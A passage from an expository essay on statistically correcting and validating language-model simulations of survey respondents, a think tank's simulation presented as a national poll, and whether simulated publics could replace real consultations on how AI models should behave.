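With w = 1 this is the original formula, and with w = 0 it is the real respondents' average. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and a suitable weight makes it at least as precise as the human answers alone. In the example the best weight is about 0.41, which gives 50.4%. With a very large simulated public, the gain in precision is

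effective number of respondents = n / (1 − ρ²)

where n is the number of real respondents and ρ is the correlation between real and simulated answers. For a correlation of 0.4 this is 400 / 0.84, or about 476 people, and the standard error falls from 2.5 points to 2.3. A correlation of 0.2 would make the 400 people count as 417, and one of 0.8 would make them count as 1,111.

The correlation is calculated across individuals, so the tuned formula would give no weight to a simulation whose individual answers were no better than chance, even if it got the national total exactly right. Without real answers, the developer couldn't know that the total was right.

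### Measured gains

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, use this method to plan whole experiments. They treat human subjects as the gold standard and a model's predictions as extra observations that may or may not be informative, and they show how to divide a budget between the two. Broska's team added 100,000 predicted decisions in moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. According to Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, the combined data gave estimates at most as precise as 11,275 human decisions would have given, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between the predicted and human decisions.

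Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested the correction on three American survey questions, which asked what people had eaten in a day, whether they lived better than their parents had, and how well Supreme Court justices keep their politics out of major cases. They simulated respondents with four methods, using small models such as Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o mini, and corrected the averages with 100 real answers. The ranges below span the four methods, with each method's results averaged over the three questions.

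| Correction | Error, as a share of the true average | Change in effective number of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% to 86% | Not calculated |
| Full (w = 1) | 7% to 19% | 32% to 43% fewer |
| Tuned | 3% to 5% | 1% to 7% more |

Most of the large drop in error came from the 100 respondents. On the Supreme Court question, the tuned weight averaged about 0.05, so the simulation had little effect on the estimate. With it, the 100 respondents were only as informative as 101 to 103 would have been without it. The largest gain on any question was 14%, for diet. Without correction, all four simulations did worse on average than a baseline with no language model. That baseline reused people's answers from the previous day or drew answers at random, and was off by 24%.

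Correcting a good simulation with a small survey can also make it worse. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a South Korean survey from May 2020 in which 1,466 people rated the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19. It used 74 respondents for correction and tested the results on the rest. On a scale from 1 to 4, people gave the false claims an average rating of 2.04. The correction moved one simulation's average from 1.77 to 2.12, closer to the human average, but moved a better simulation's average from 2.02 to 2.11, further away.

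The correction moved the results of all four prompt-only simulations from between 1.77 and 2.06 to 2.11 or 2.12. It seems to have replaced them with roughly the average of the 74 people, including whatever was unusual about that group.

Van Loon and Kanopka, who wrote software for experiments of this kind, are more optimistic. In *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026), they expect that the method can substantially increase precision. Better models might prove them right. But Hullman and colleagues point out that people's answers are hard for any method to predict, because people change their answers when asked again and their view on one issue is often a poor guide to their view on another. Tuned correction is therefore a good safeguard against a bad simulation, but so far it has only slightly reduced the number of interviews researchers need.

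### Groups and combinations of opinions

A correction for the whole population can make the estimate for one group less accurate. Suppose a simulation overstates support by 2 points among women and by 14 among men. With equal numbers of each, the average error is 8 points. Subtracting 8 from everyone makes the overall estimate right, but the estimate for women is then 6 points too low and the estimate for men 6 points too high. Krsteski and colleagues found this pattern in the diet survey, where the error for men fell from 13.9% to 8.7% but the error for women rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. The error fell for the other five groups they checked.

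If the simulation's errors for the two parties cancel out, the national total may need no correction even though the estimates for both parties are wrong. Correcting each group separately fixes this, but it requires enough real people in each. A group that makes up 3% of the public would supply about 12 of 400 respondents, and an estimate from 12 people has a standard error of about 14 points.

Correcting totals also doesn't fix the correlations between opinions. When Bang and colleagues adjusted each question's simulated answers to match the real totals, opinions on unrelated issues were still 1.5 times as strongly correlated as real people's in one test and 2.4 times in another. Adjusting the answers within each party necessarily removed the exaggerated gap between the parties, but errors in the correlations remained.

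A pipeline that trains on vote shares, like the simulated assembly, can use the corrected shares. Developers who train on written answers have a bigger problem because, as Krsteski and colleagues note, the correction adjusts a number and leaves the simulated responses as biased as before.

### Training the simulator on survey answers

Developers can also train the simulator on real answers, hoping it will do better on new questions. Choi and colleagues review several encouraging attempts. In the largest, Kolluri and colleagues trained two open models on about 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 participants in social science studies. The models' prediction errors on new experiments were 30% and 26% lower than GPT-4o's. Another team trained models to match national survey results and reported that the improvement carried over to new questions and countries.

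The benefit isn't guaranteed, though. One simulator that Krsteski and colleagues tested had been trained on results for 3,229 questions from Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, the survey that had asked their two opinion questions. Before correction, its averages for those questions were off by 45% and 33%. Prompting a model with only demographic and political details worked about as well, with errors of 48% and 31%.

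Choi and colleagues got mixed results when they trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on data from only 74 people. One version of the model wrote out its ratings, and the other used an added component to choose among the possible ratings. Their main measure was how well each respondent told true claims from false ones. The version with the added component had the highest correlation with real people on this measure, 0.37, compared with 0.31 for the best simulation that used only prompts and 0.17 for the version that wrote out its ratings. Choi and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance may explain part of the difference.

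The better version also did worse for some groups than for others. Choi and colleagues scored how well it reproduced the links between people's characteristics and their ability to tell true claims from false ones, with 1 being a perfect match. It scored 0.85 overall but 0.40 for conservatives. The test included only 215 conservatives, so the plausible range for their score runs from 0 to 0.65. Choi and colleagues call the result suggestive, which seems right.

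A developer can't use the same people to train the simulator and to correct it, because the check would be circular even though the data are real. If the simulator has memorised 74 people's answers, their simulated twins give identical answers, so the measured gap is zero and the correction changes nothing. In the experiment, the version that wrote out its ratings gave the false claims an average of 1.57, well below the true average of 2.04, and correcting it with its own training respondents moved its average only to 1.58.

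The developer has to divide the real answers between training and correction. With 1,000 answers about diet, Krsteski and colleagues got the lowest bias by using 200 for training and 800 for correction. But they recommend training on all the available answers when the model will be used for follow-up questions, which the correction doesn't cover. A developer with thousands of unpolled comparisons is closer to that situation. Training on all the answers would leave none to test whether the training had worked.

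### How many people a simulation is worth

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, estimate how far a developer should trust a simulation on a question that nobody has answered. They take similar questions that real people have answered and simulate many answers to each. They then calculate the margin of error from the first 10 simulated answers, the first 20 and so on. With few answers, the margins are wide and usually include the real result. With more, they narrow around the simulation's average and begin to exclude the real result. The largest number of simulated answers at which the margins still rarely exclude it, after an adjustment for some extra width built into the margins, is roughly the number of people the simulation is worth.

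Huang and colleagues compare such a model to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. A model worth 58 people behaves as though 58 people inside it took turns answering, so a developer who asks it 10,000 times still only gets answers from those 58.

GPT-4o achieved that figure on 385 Pew opinion questions, the best result among eight models. Llama-3.3-70B, which cast the votes in the simulated assembly, scored lower, and the newer GPT-5 mini scored below GPT-3.5 Turbo. For predicting whether school pupils would answer mathematics questions correctly, every model was worth about 20 people or fewer.

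For a yes-or-no question with evenly split opinion, a sample of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 points, while the usual formula gives 1 point for 10,000 respondents. The conversion is rough, because the Pew questions had five options, but it shows how misleading the size of a simulated sample can be. The assembly collected about 410 simulated votes on each outcome, which probably carried only as much information as the votes of far fewer real people.

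In the carbon tax example, the correction formula made 400 people count as 476, but it needed their answers about the carbon tax. Huang and colleagues' method needs no human answers to a new question, provided the question resembles the old ones. However, its guarantee is an average over questions, so a margin that includes the truth 95% of the time could miss mostly on contested policies, where a developer most needs it.

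### Checks without a correction

Many researchers simply show that a model matches people in one setting and then use it in another. Hullman and colleagues call this approach heuristic. They consider it useful for exploring ideas but not for drawing firm conclusions, because a good match on some questions doesn't rule out systematic errors on others.

As an example, they cite a comparison by Cui and colleagues covering 156 published experiments. Models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects that had been significant in people. But they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none, so a developer who looked only at the first figure would have trusted the simulations too much.

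High accuracy for individuals isn't enough either. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, a model's labels were right 90% of the time, yet an analysis that used them could misstate a relationship by about 30%. This happens when the errors are correlated with a variable the researcher is studying. If nearly all of a simulator's mistakes make Republicans look more conservative than they are, it can be right about most people and still badly misestimate the gap between the parties.

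In *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) propose checking whether simulated opinions are logically consistent and whether they agree with what stakeholders expect. Neither check needs a large survey. They applied the checks to nine models simulating opinions relevant to content moderation and fact-checking, and also tried fine-tuning and putting examples in the prompt. No combination passed the full assessment.

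These checks are useful mainly for catching flawed simulations. If simulated voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the developer learns that something is wrong with the simulation without paying for a survey. Passing is much weaker evidence, since a simulation that overstated everyone's support for a carbon tax by 15 points could pass both checks. The second check also depends on stakeholders' expectations being right. If they believe the same stereotypes about rural voters that the simulator reproduces, they won't notice them in its answers.

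### What a sound hold-out requires

A developer who changes the prompt after seeing results on held-out answers has used those answers to design the prompt. Testing the new prompt therefore requires new respondents.

Testing a simulation on new respondents isn't enough if the questions have been polled before, because the model may have learned the published results. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing models with human subjects, only one of which tested the model's predictions on new scenarios. A developer who plans to use the simulation on unpolled questions needs to test it on questions that nobody has polled before.

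The answers should also have been collected after the simulator's training data ends. Companies usually publish a training cut-off date for their most capable models but not the training data, so Hullman and colleagues advise researchers who can't inspect the data to study only material from after that date. This precaution fails if the model can search the web during the test.

Public opinion may have changed after the model's cut-off, which would add error when its predictions are compared with newer answers. One way to account for this is to put questions from published polls and new questions in the same survey. The passage of time would affect both kinds, so a much larger error on the new questions would suggest that the model had been relying on published polls for the old ones.

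The developer should report results for each group, with enough people in each to detect an error that matters, along with how well two samples of real people agree with each other. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė included that comparison in their study of Lithuanian employees and fixed their main analysis plan before they queried any model. They also trained a statistical predictor on simulated employees and tested it on held-out real ones. It did worse than guessing the average for everyone, while a predictor trained on real employees explained 28% of the variation. The simulated answers looked plausible, and a less demanding test would not have revealed the problem.

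### Questions that nobody has polled

The correction formula requires answers from real people, so for a question that has none, the developer has to derive a correction from other questions. Hullman and colleagues describe methods that learn to predict the model's error from the features of each case and then subtract the prediction. But two explanations of an error can fit the polled questions equally well and give very different corrections for a new one.

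In the earlier model of the loop, s is support among simulated citizens, v is the simulator's own support, λ is its pull and c is other error. If the developer has estimated λ and c from polled questions, real support on a new question should be

estimated h = (s − λv − c) / (1 − λ)

In the earlier invented example, 55% of the public supports a policy, v is 95% and s is 70%. The correction recovers the 55% whether the pull causes all of the error (λ = 0.375, c = 0) or none of it (λ = 0, c = 15). If the simulator's own support for a new policy is 20% and simulated support is 50%, real support is 68% under the first explanation and 35% under the second. A developer who had polled only the first policy couldn't tell which was right.

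Polling more questions would distinguish between the two explanations, but it wouldn't help much if most of the error followed neither pattern. For example, on the eight South Korean policy choices from Jang and colleagues, the estimated pull with demographic personas was 0.40. Applying the formula with that value, and assuming no other error, reduces the typical (root-mean-square) error only from 32 points to 29, even after capping two impossible estimates at 100%. This test also favors the formula, because the pull was estimated from the same eight questions.

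The average size of the errors is easier to measure. Hullman and colleagues describe a design by Manning and Horton in which researchers first list every scenario they care about, then choose some at random to put to people. They use part of this sample to pick the best prompt and the rest to measure its accuracy. This accuracy estimate applies to the whole list, including scenarios that no one has answered, and it holds even if the model has memorised some scenarios.

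The simulated assembly's outcomes suit this design because they form a definite list of 69,378 pairs. A developer could pick 200 pairs at random and collect 100 human answers per pair, which would take 400 people answering 50 questions each. If the simulated vote shares were typically 15 points off, the survey would measure that error to within about 2 points. It would show whether the simulated votes were fit to train on, but not which of the remaining pairs were wrong.

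### Survey answers that come from a model

Correcting a simulation this way assumes that people wrote the survey answers. Many online panels pay people for each questionnaire, which gives respondents a reason to let a language model fill it in. If some of those model-written answers resemble the simulator's, using the survey to correct the simulator becomes slightly circular too.

In the carbon tax example, real people's support was 50% and their twins' was 61%. If one in ten of the 400 answers came from a model with the same leanings as the simulator, measured support would be 51.1%, and the corrected figure would be 52.1% instead of 51%. In general, the share of artificial answers equals the share of the simulator's error that remains after the correction. One in ten is tolerable here, but a larger sample from the same panel wouldn't remove the error. The artificial answers would also raise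 the correlation between "real" and simulated answers, making the result look more precise than it was.

Even a modest share of simulated answers in the survey data could matter over several generations. In the earlier case with λ = 1.2, the bias shrank when 20% of the training signal was real. If a fifth of those supposedly real answers came from the simulator, only 16% of the signal would be real, and the bias would slowly grow.

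Developers can reduce the risk of AI-generated survey answers by recruiting from addresses or voter lists and interviewing people by phone or face to face, though this costs more. A panel that recruits its members at random and keeps them for years, as Pew's does, is probably safer than one that anyone can join. If AI-generated answers come from a different model than the simulator, their errors may differ from the simulator's, but models' values are similar enough that developers shouldn't count on that difference.

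### The cost of asking people

Mazeika and colleagues simulated six votes on each of 12,746 questions, or 76,476 judgements in total. A survey could collect that many from real people, because each judgement is a choice between two short descriptions and one person can make many of them. If each person answered 50, the survey would need about 1,530 people, roughly the size of an ordinary national poll.

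Van Loon and Kanopka say a typical survey response costs several dollars. At an assumed $5 per person, surveying 1,530 people would cost about $7,650, less than a third of DemNext's figure for a small local assembly. Interviewing a random sample by phone would cost several times more, but still far less than training a leading model.

The developer could survey half as many people. The assembly probably voted on each pair in both orders, but a human survey can ask about each pair once and randomize the order within it. This reduces the total to 38,238 judgements, or about 765 people.

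These numbers weaken the argument that only a simulation can compare enough outcomes. In the earlier example of 500 outcomes, Mazeika and colleagues' sampling rule calls for votes on only about 8,966 of the 124,750 pairs, because a model that ranks the outcomes can estimate the rest. Getting six human votes on each sampled pair would take about 1,080 people, compared with about 15,000 to cover every pair.

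A survey like this also has weaknesses. People get tired of comparing things as unrelated as kayaks and interest rates, and may answer carelessly when asked 50 such questions in a row. Six votes per pair are enough to rank the outcomes roughly, but measuring a close result on a contested policy would take hundreds. Getting results for small groups or many countries would multiply the cost. Respondents also wouldn't deliberate with each other, as members of an assembly do.

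Simulation still has a clearer advantage where developers need long written answers or must test many versions of a model on the same respondents. It can also help in preparing a survey, and Hullman and colleagues suggest running a planned study on simulated subjects first to catch questions that people might misunderstand. For simple choices, though, simulation saves little money. At $5 for 50 answers, a human judgement costs 10 cents. The tuned correction in the carbon tax example was worth 76 extra respondents, who would cost $7.60.

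## How real publics are consulted, and whether an accurate simulation could replace them

At least two leading AI developers have each asked about 1,000 real people how their models should behave. Putting the simulated assembly's questions to real voters would take roughly the same number of people.

### What developers have asked people

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited about 1,000 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They aimed for a sample roughly representative in age, gender, income and geography, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Participants could vote on existing rules or add their own on Polis, an open-source platform for finding out what large groups think.

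The project built on Constitutional AI, a training method in which written principles steer a model's behaviour. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* argues that written principles make public oversight easier because people can understand and contribute to them. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) trained a model on the public's principles. It showed less bias than a comparison model on nine social dimensions and did equally well on other tasks. The lower bias is welcome, but it doesn't show that the model behaves the way the participants wanted.

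OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation on the Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Roughly 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI had already mentioned pilot studies of about the same size in February 2025.

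That makes between 5,000 and 20,000 rankings. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, so OpenAI collected between 30,000 and 120,000 comparisons, compared with 76,476 votes in the simulated assembly. The six comparisons in a ranking aren't independent, but a company can gather human judgements on this scale.

OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and the disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI concludes that participants largely agree with the Spec. But it acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affects how it interprets the document, so some of the agreement could come from that training. Having the same model rank the answers without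 seeing the Spec would show how much of the agreement does.

A researcher read the participants' responses and proposed changes to the Spec. Separately, a reasoning model proposed changes that would bring the Spec-based rankings closer to the participants' own. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the reasoning model missed. OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant, and its published results cover the wording of the Spec, not changes in how a model behaves.

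OpenAI's account mentions no simulated participants. Language models wrote answers for people to rank, interpreted the Spec and drafted some of the changes, but the preferences came from people. A model's leanings could still affect the outcome, for instance if the four answers left out the one many participants would have preferred. Participants could partly make up for this by writing their own criteria for a good answer.

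### A simulation reported as a poll

Simulated opinion has entered public debate, in at least one case without a clear label. On March 19, 2026, Heartland Forward (2026), an Arkansas think tank, announced that nearly nine in ten Americans view maternal mortality as a serious problem, and wrote of "A Clear National Mandate" for reform. A note near the end of the press release attributes the research to Aaru and its "simulation-based polling methodology". Aaru, which New Statesman (2026) describes as a billion-dollar New York start-up, uses AI-generated personas as respondents, so no Americans had answered the questions.

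Some of the findings make sense only if the respondents are real people. In Heartland Forward's *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), nearly 60% of simulated respondents report that they or someone close to them has had complications in pregnancy or childbirth. The same summary states that Aaru's approach, unlike traditional polling, is not subject to factors like bias. The comparisons between simulations and real surveys make that claim very hard to believe.

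Axios, a news site, cited Aaru's findings on the day of the press release without mentioning that they came from a simulation. It later added an editor's note and described Aaru as "an AI simulation research firm". The corrected article, *Olivia Walton* (2026), still states that the findings "show that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses". The underlying figures were 52.6% for physicians and 52.1% for nurses, as messengers on maternal health. Even the best two models in Shor and colleagues' comparison had a median error of 6.5 points, so a simulation of similar accuracy couldn't establish that there was a majority. Twelve days later, another Axios article, *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* (2026), repeated the figure that 88% of Americans see maternal mortality as a serious issue and attributed it to the think tank.

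In the *New York Times* essay *It's Called Silicon Sampling, and It's Going to Ruin Public Opinion Polling*, Weatherby and Recht (2026) use the case to attack the whole practice. They argue that polling data has value only because it summarises what actual people believe. They also warn that simulated polls could influence public opinion while appearing to report it, according to Tangermann's *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say*.

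In the blog post *Unreal Is Here* (2026), Recht explains why he thinks pollsters find simulation tempting. So few people respond to polls that pollsters already adjust their results heavily with statistical models, and a published percentage partly reflects the pollster's beliefs about the population. If the only goal is to predict an election, which Recht thinks it shouldn't be, interviews look like an expensive step that pollsters could drop.

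In Silver Bulletin, his newsletter on polls and forecasts, Nate Silver accepts that polling involves a lot of modelling. But he distinguishes between adjusting real answers and predicting what people would have answered, because only a poll collects new data. He adds that a model won't detect a shift of opinion in a group that pollsters rarely reach, such as young Black men who voted for Trump, so he would spend more on reaching those voters.

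One answer, given in an article from Harvard's Ash Center, is that simulated panels can look up the same current news and social media as the people they represent. A simulation would still have to predict how people react to new events, though, and Bang and colleagues' personas reacted to a news passage more than four times as strongly as real people did.

Aaru's own record is hard to judge, because one close election can't show whether its method is better than using real polls. Just before the 2024 presidential election, its model had Kamala Harris ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, all of which she lost. But it gave her only a 50.5% chance of winning overall, close to the 48.2% she had that day in Silver Bulletin's forecast, which used real polls.

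Poll aggregators have a more technical reason for caution. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) points out that averaging simulations removes less error than averaging polls, because simulations often draw on the same sources, including earlier polls. If some of those polls contain simulated respondents, then simulations are drawing on earlier simulations, which is circular even though no one is training a model's values. FiftyPlusOne therefore excludes even polls that mix real and simulated respondents. Silver Bulletin describes one such poll, with 373 people and 114 AI agents. If the agents were off by 10 points, the poll's result would shift by about 2.3 points.

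In July a project of the same think tank commissioned a poll of 1,001 real registered voters. Axios' *Poll* (2026) reports that 77% said maternal health in America needs to improve, and 13 of 15 policy proposals had at least 80% support. Aaru had also reported broad support, 76% to 79%, for its three main policies, though the questions differ too much for a precise comparison. The simulation may well have been broadly accurate. If so, the more interesting objections are those that apply even to an accurate simulation.

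### What an accurate prediction leaves out

In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, Courtney Kennedy, who leads Pew's work on survey methods, accepts that AI may get better at imitating people's answers. Pew has run experiments with simulated respondents, but it publishes only real people's opinions. Kennedy argues that polls give the public a voice, and that asking people is a core part of polling.

Even if a model could predict every election perfectly, few people would want to cancel elections. Unlike predictions, elections give governments the authority to act and change how politicians behave, because politicians know that voters can remove them.

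The argument from consent applies to real consultations as well as simulated ones, which weakens it as an objection to simulation. A fictional bus driver in Ohio can't consent, and real bus drivers haven't agreed to let her speak for them. But they haven't agreed to let a few strangers speak for them in a poll either, and a consultation of 1,000 Americans leaves out more than 99.999% of the country's adults. Simulating particular people is different because they can consent or refuse, and a detailed copy of someone's political opinions may need their explicit permission.

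Real participants can also change a consultation in ways its organisers didn't plan, by refusing to answer, objecting that a question is loaded, or raising a concern that nobody had thought of. People on Polis, for example, could add their own rules. If a company misrepresents participants' views, they can say so publicly. A simulated citizen can generate a complaint, but the developer may be the only one who reads it, and can change the prompt and rerun the simulation.

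This last possibility creates a practical problem that *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) calls "results shopping", where someone in a political party commissions simulations until one gives the result they want. If 20 equally reasonable prompts give results with a standard deviation of 5 points, the most favourable result will be about 9 points above the average. People can shop for results with real polls too, but 20 polls cost about 20 times as much as one.

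Tangermann cites work by Jamie Cummins, a psychologist at the University of Bern, who found that a few choices in setting up a simulation can greatly change how closely it matches human data. Novelli and colleagues recommend that parties document how they designed each simulation, have different teams commission and interpret it, and bring in outside auditors when the stakes are high.

Companies' consultations of real people aren't very democratic either. OpenAI's participants gave advice, but the company decided what to do with it, and nobody outside could overrule that decision. The company did have some good reasons not to simply follow the advice, since people ranking individual answers weren't led to consider whether a permissive rule would make mass manipulation easier.

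OpenAI published the participants' responses, so outsiders can check its interpretation of them. If a developer published a simulated public's answers, outsiders could check whether it had counted them correctly, but they would need to survey real people to learn whether anyone holds those views.

### First answers and considered judgements

A perfect simulation of a poll would predict only what people first tell a pollster. In the July poll, the share of voters who said maternal health needs to improve rose from 77% to 86% after they received information about it, and among Republican women it rose by 21 points. This wasn't deliberation, because the voters only received information and the sponsor was campaigning for reform, but it shows how much people's answers can change within a single interview.

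OpenAI acknowledges a similar limit to its consultation, in which participants judged answers in isolation. They did not, for example, weigh looser rules on erotica against children's safety. The company wants future participants to have more context and more time to deliberate.

A developer could instead try to simulate the views people would reach after deliberating. The South Korean reactor case isn't encouraging. Simulated debate produced a majority against building in every model, while about 59% of the real participants favoured building after deliberation. A better simulation might get this right, but it still couldn't give anyone the experience of taking part. People who deliberate often learn a lot about the issue, and afterwards they can explain their recommendation to neighbours who weren't there.

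Novelli and colleagues draw a related distinction for the focus groups that political parties run. They argue that a party needs a group of real people, however low the stakes, if it wants to see how voters form their views by talking to one another, because simulated participants agree too readily, drift out of character and suppress minority views. Simulation can help a party that only wants to compare campaign messages, under conditions that become stricter as the consequences of mistakes become more serious.

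| How the party will use the results | What Novelli and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|
| Internal brainstorming | Simple personas are acceptable, even without data from real voters |
| Limited, reversible decisions, such as scheduling | Simulations based on real data, with people helping to correct them |
| Advertising and voter targeting | Simulations that people have helped to correct, followed by a test on real people before launch |

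They illustrate this with an imaginary campaign that has three messages for swing voters. The simulated voters respond best to message A. Real voters feel more strongly about message B, and their doubts about A differ from the simulated voters' doubts. The party chooses B, then uses simulation again to find out how opponents might attack it.

Part of Novelli and colleagues' argument depends on the current state of the technology. If simulated participants stopped agreeing too readily and drifting out of character, one reason for insisting on real groups would disappear. Better models wouldn't affect their other argument, that people should decide what a party finally endorses and that simulation may inform only what the party tests.

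Novelli and colleagues also worry that parties will lose the skill of interpreting real conversations, such as telling polite agreement from real enthusiasm. They argue that this skill comes from long practice, and a party can't rebuild it in the middle of an election campaign. An AI company that stopped consulting people might have the same difficulty when it most needed to know what they thought.

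Novelli and colleagues wrote their rules for political parties, but the values of a widely used AI model would surely belong in their highest-stakes category. Under those rules, a developer could use a simulated assembly to decide which questions to put to people, but it would have to check the results with real people before releasing a model trained on the assembly's votes. The rules also say that parties should never present simulated findings to outsiders as authentic public opinion. Heartland Forward's press release would have broken that rule.

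### What simulation can add

Real consultations leave people out too. OpenAI's participants had to read English, and someone with two jobs is less likely to join a four-day assembly. A simulated participant could at least raise the concerns of an absent group, for example in a classroom discussion among students from similar backgrounds. But models often have the least training data about the groups that organisers find hardest to recruit. Organisers who can simulate these people also have less reason to recruit them.

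The need to cover many questions is a better argument for simulation. OpenAI's participants saw at most 20 prompts each, while users ask its models an enormous variety of questions, so a developer needs a way to extend people's judgements to cases they never saw. OpenAI does this with a written Spec and a model that interprets it, and a simulated public would be another way. Both depend on a model's predictions, but people can read a written rule and ask for a change, whereas they would find it much harder to object to thousands of simulated votes.

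Some companies that sell simulations make fairly modest claims for them. Ben Warner, a co-founder of Electric Twin, told Silver Bulletin that polls and simulations suit different jobs. He doubted that other data would predict people's votes better than asking them would, but thought his system would be useful for modelling turnout.

Simulation may be most useful for producing a first draft. A health official early in a new pandemic might have three days to gather opinions on travel restrictions. In minutes, a language model can write a discussion among simulated citizens, including people with family abroad and people who have nowhere to quarantine. The official could send a summary to community groups and ask them what it gets wrong. In *Artificial Utopia*, Oswald (2025) similarly argues for using simulations to test new forms of democracy, including citizens' assemblies, because mistakes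 in a simulation do much less harm.

A draft can also influence the people who revise it. If the simulated discussion leaves out an important concern, the real participants may not think of it either, and their approval of the final version will partly reflect the simulator's choices. An organiser could test for this by giving the draft to some groups and a blank page to others, then comparing their recommendations. A developer who used a simulated public to draft rules for a model would also need to show the final rules to real people. OpenAI skipped that step in 2025, although it acknowledges that going back to ask people is the only way to know whether they support a proposed change.
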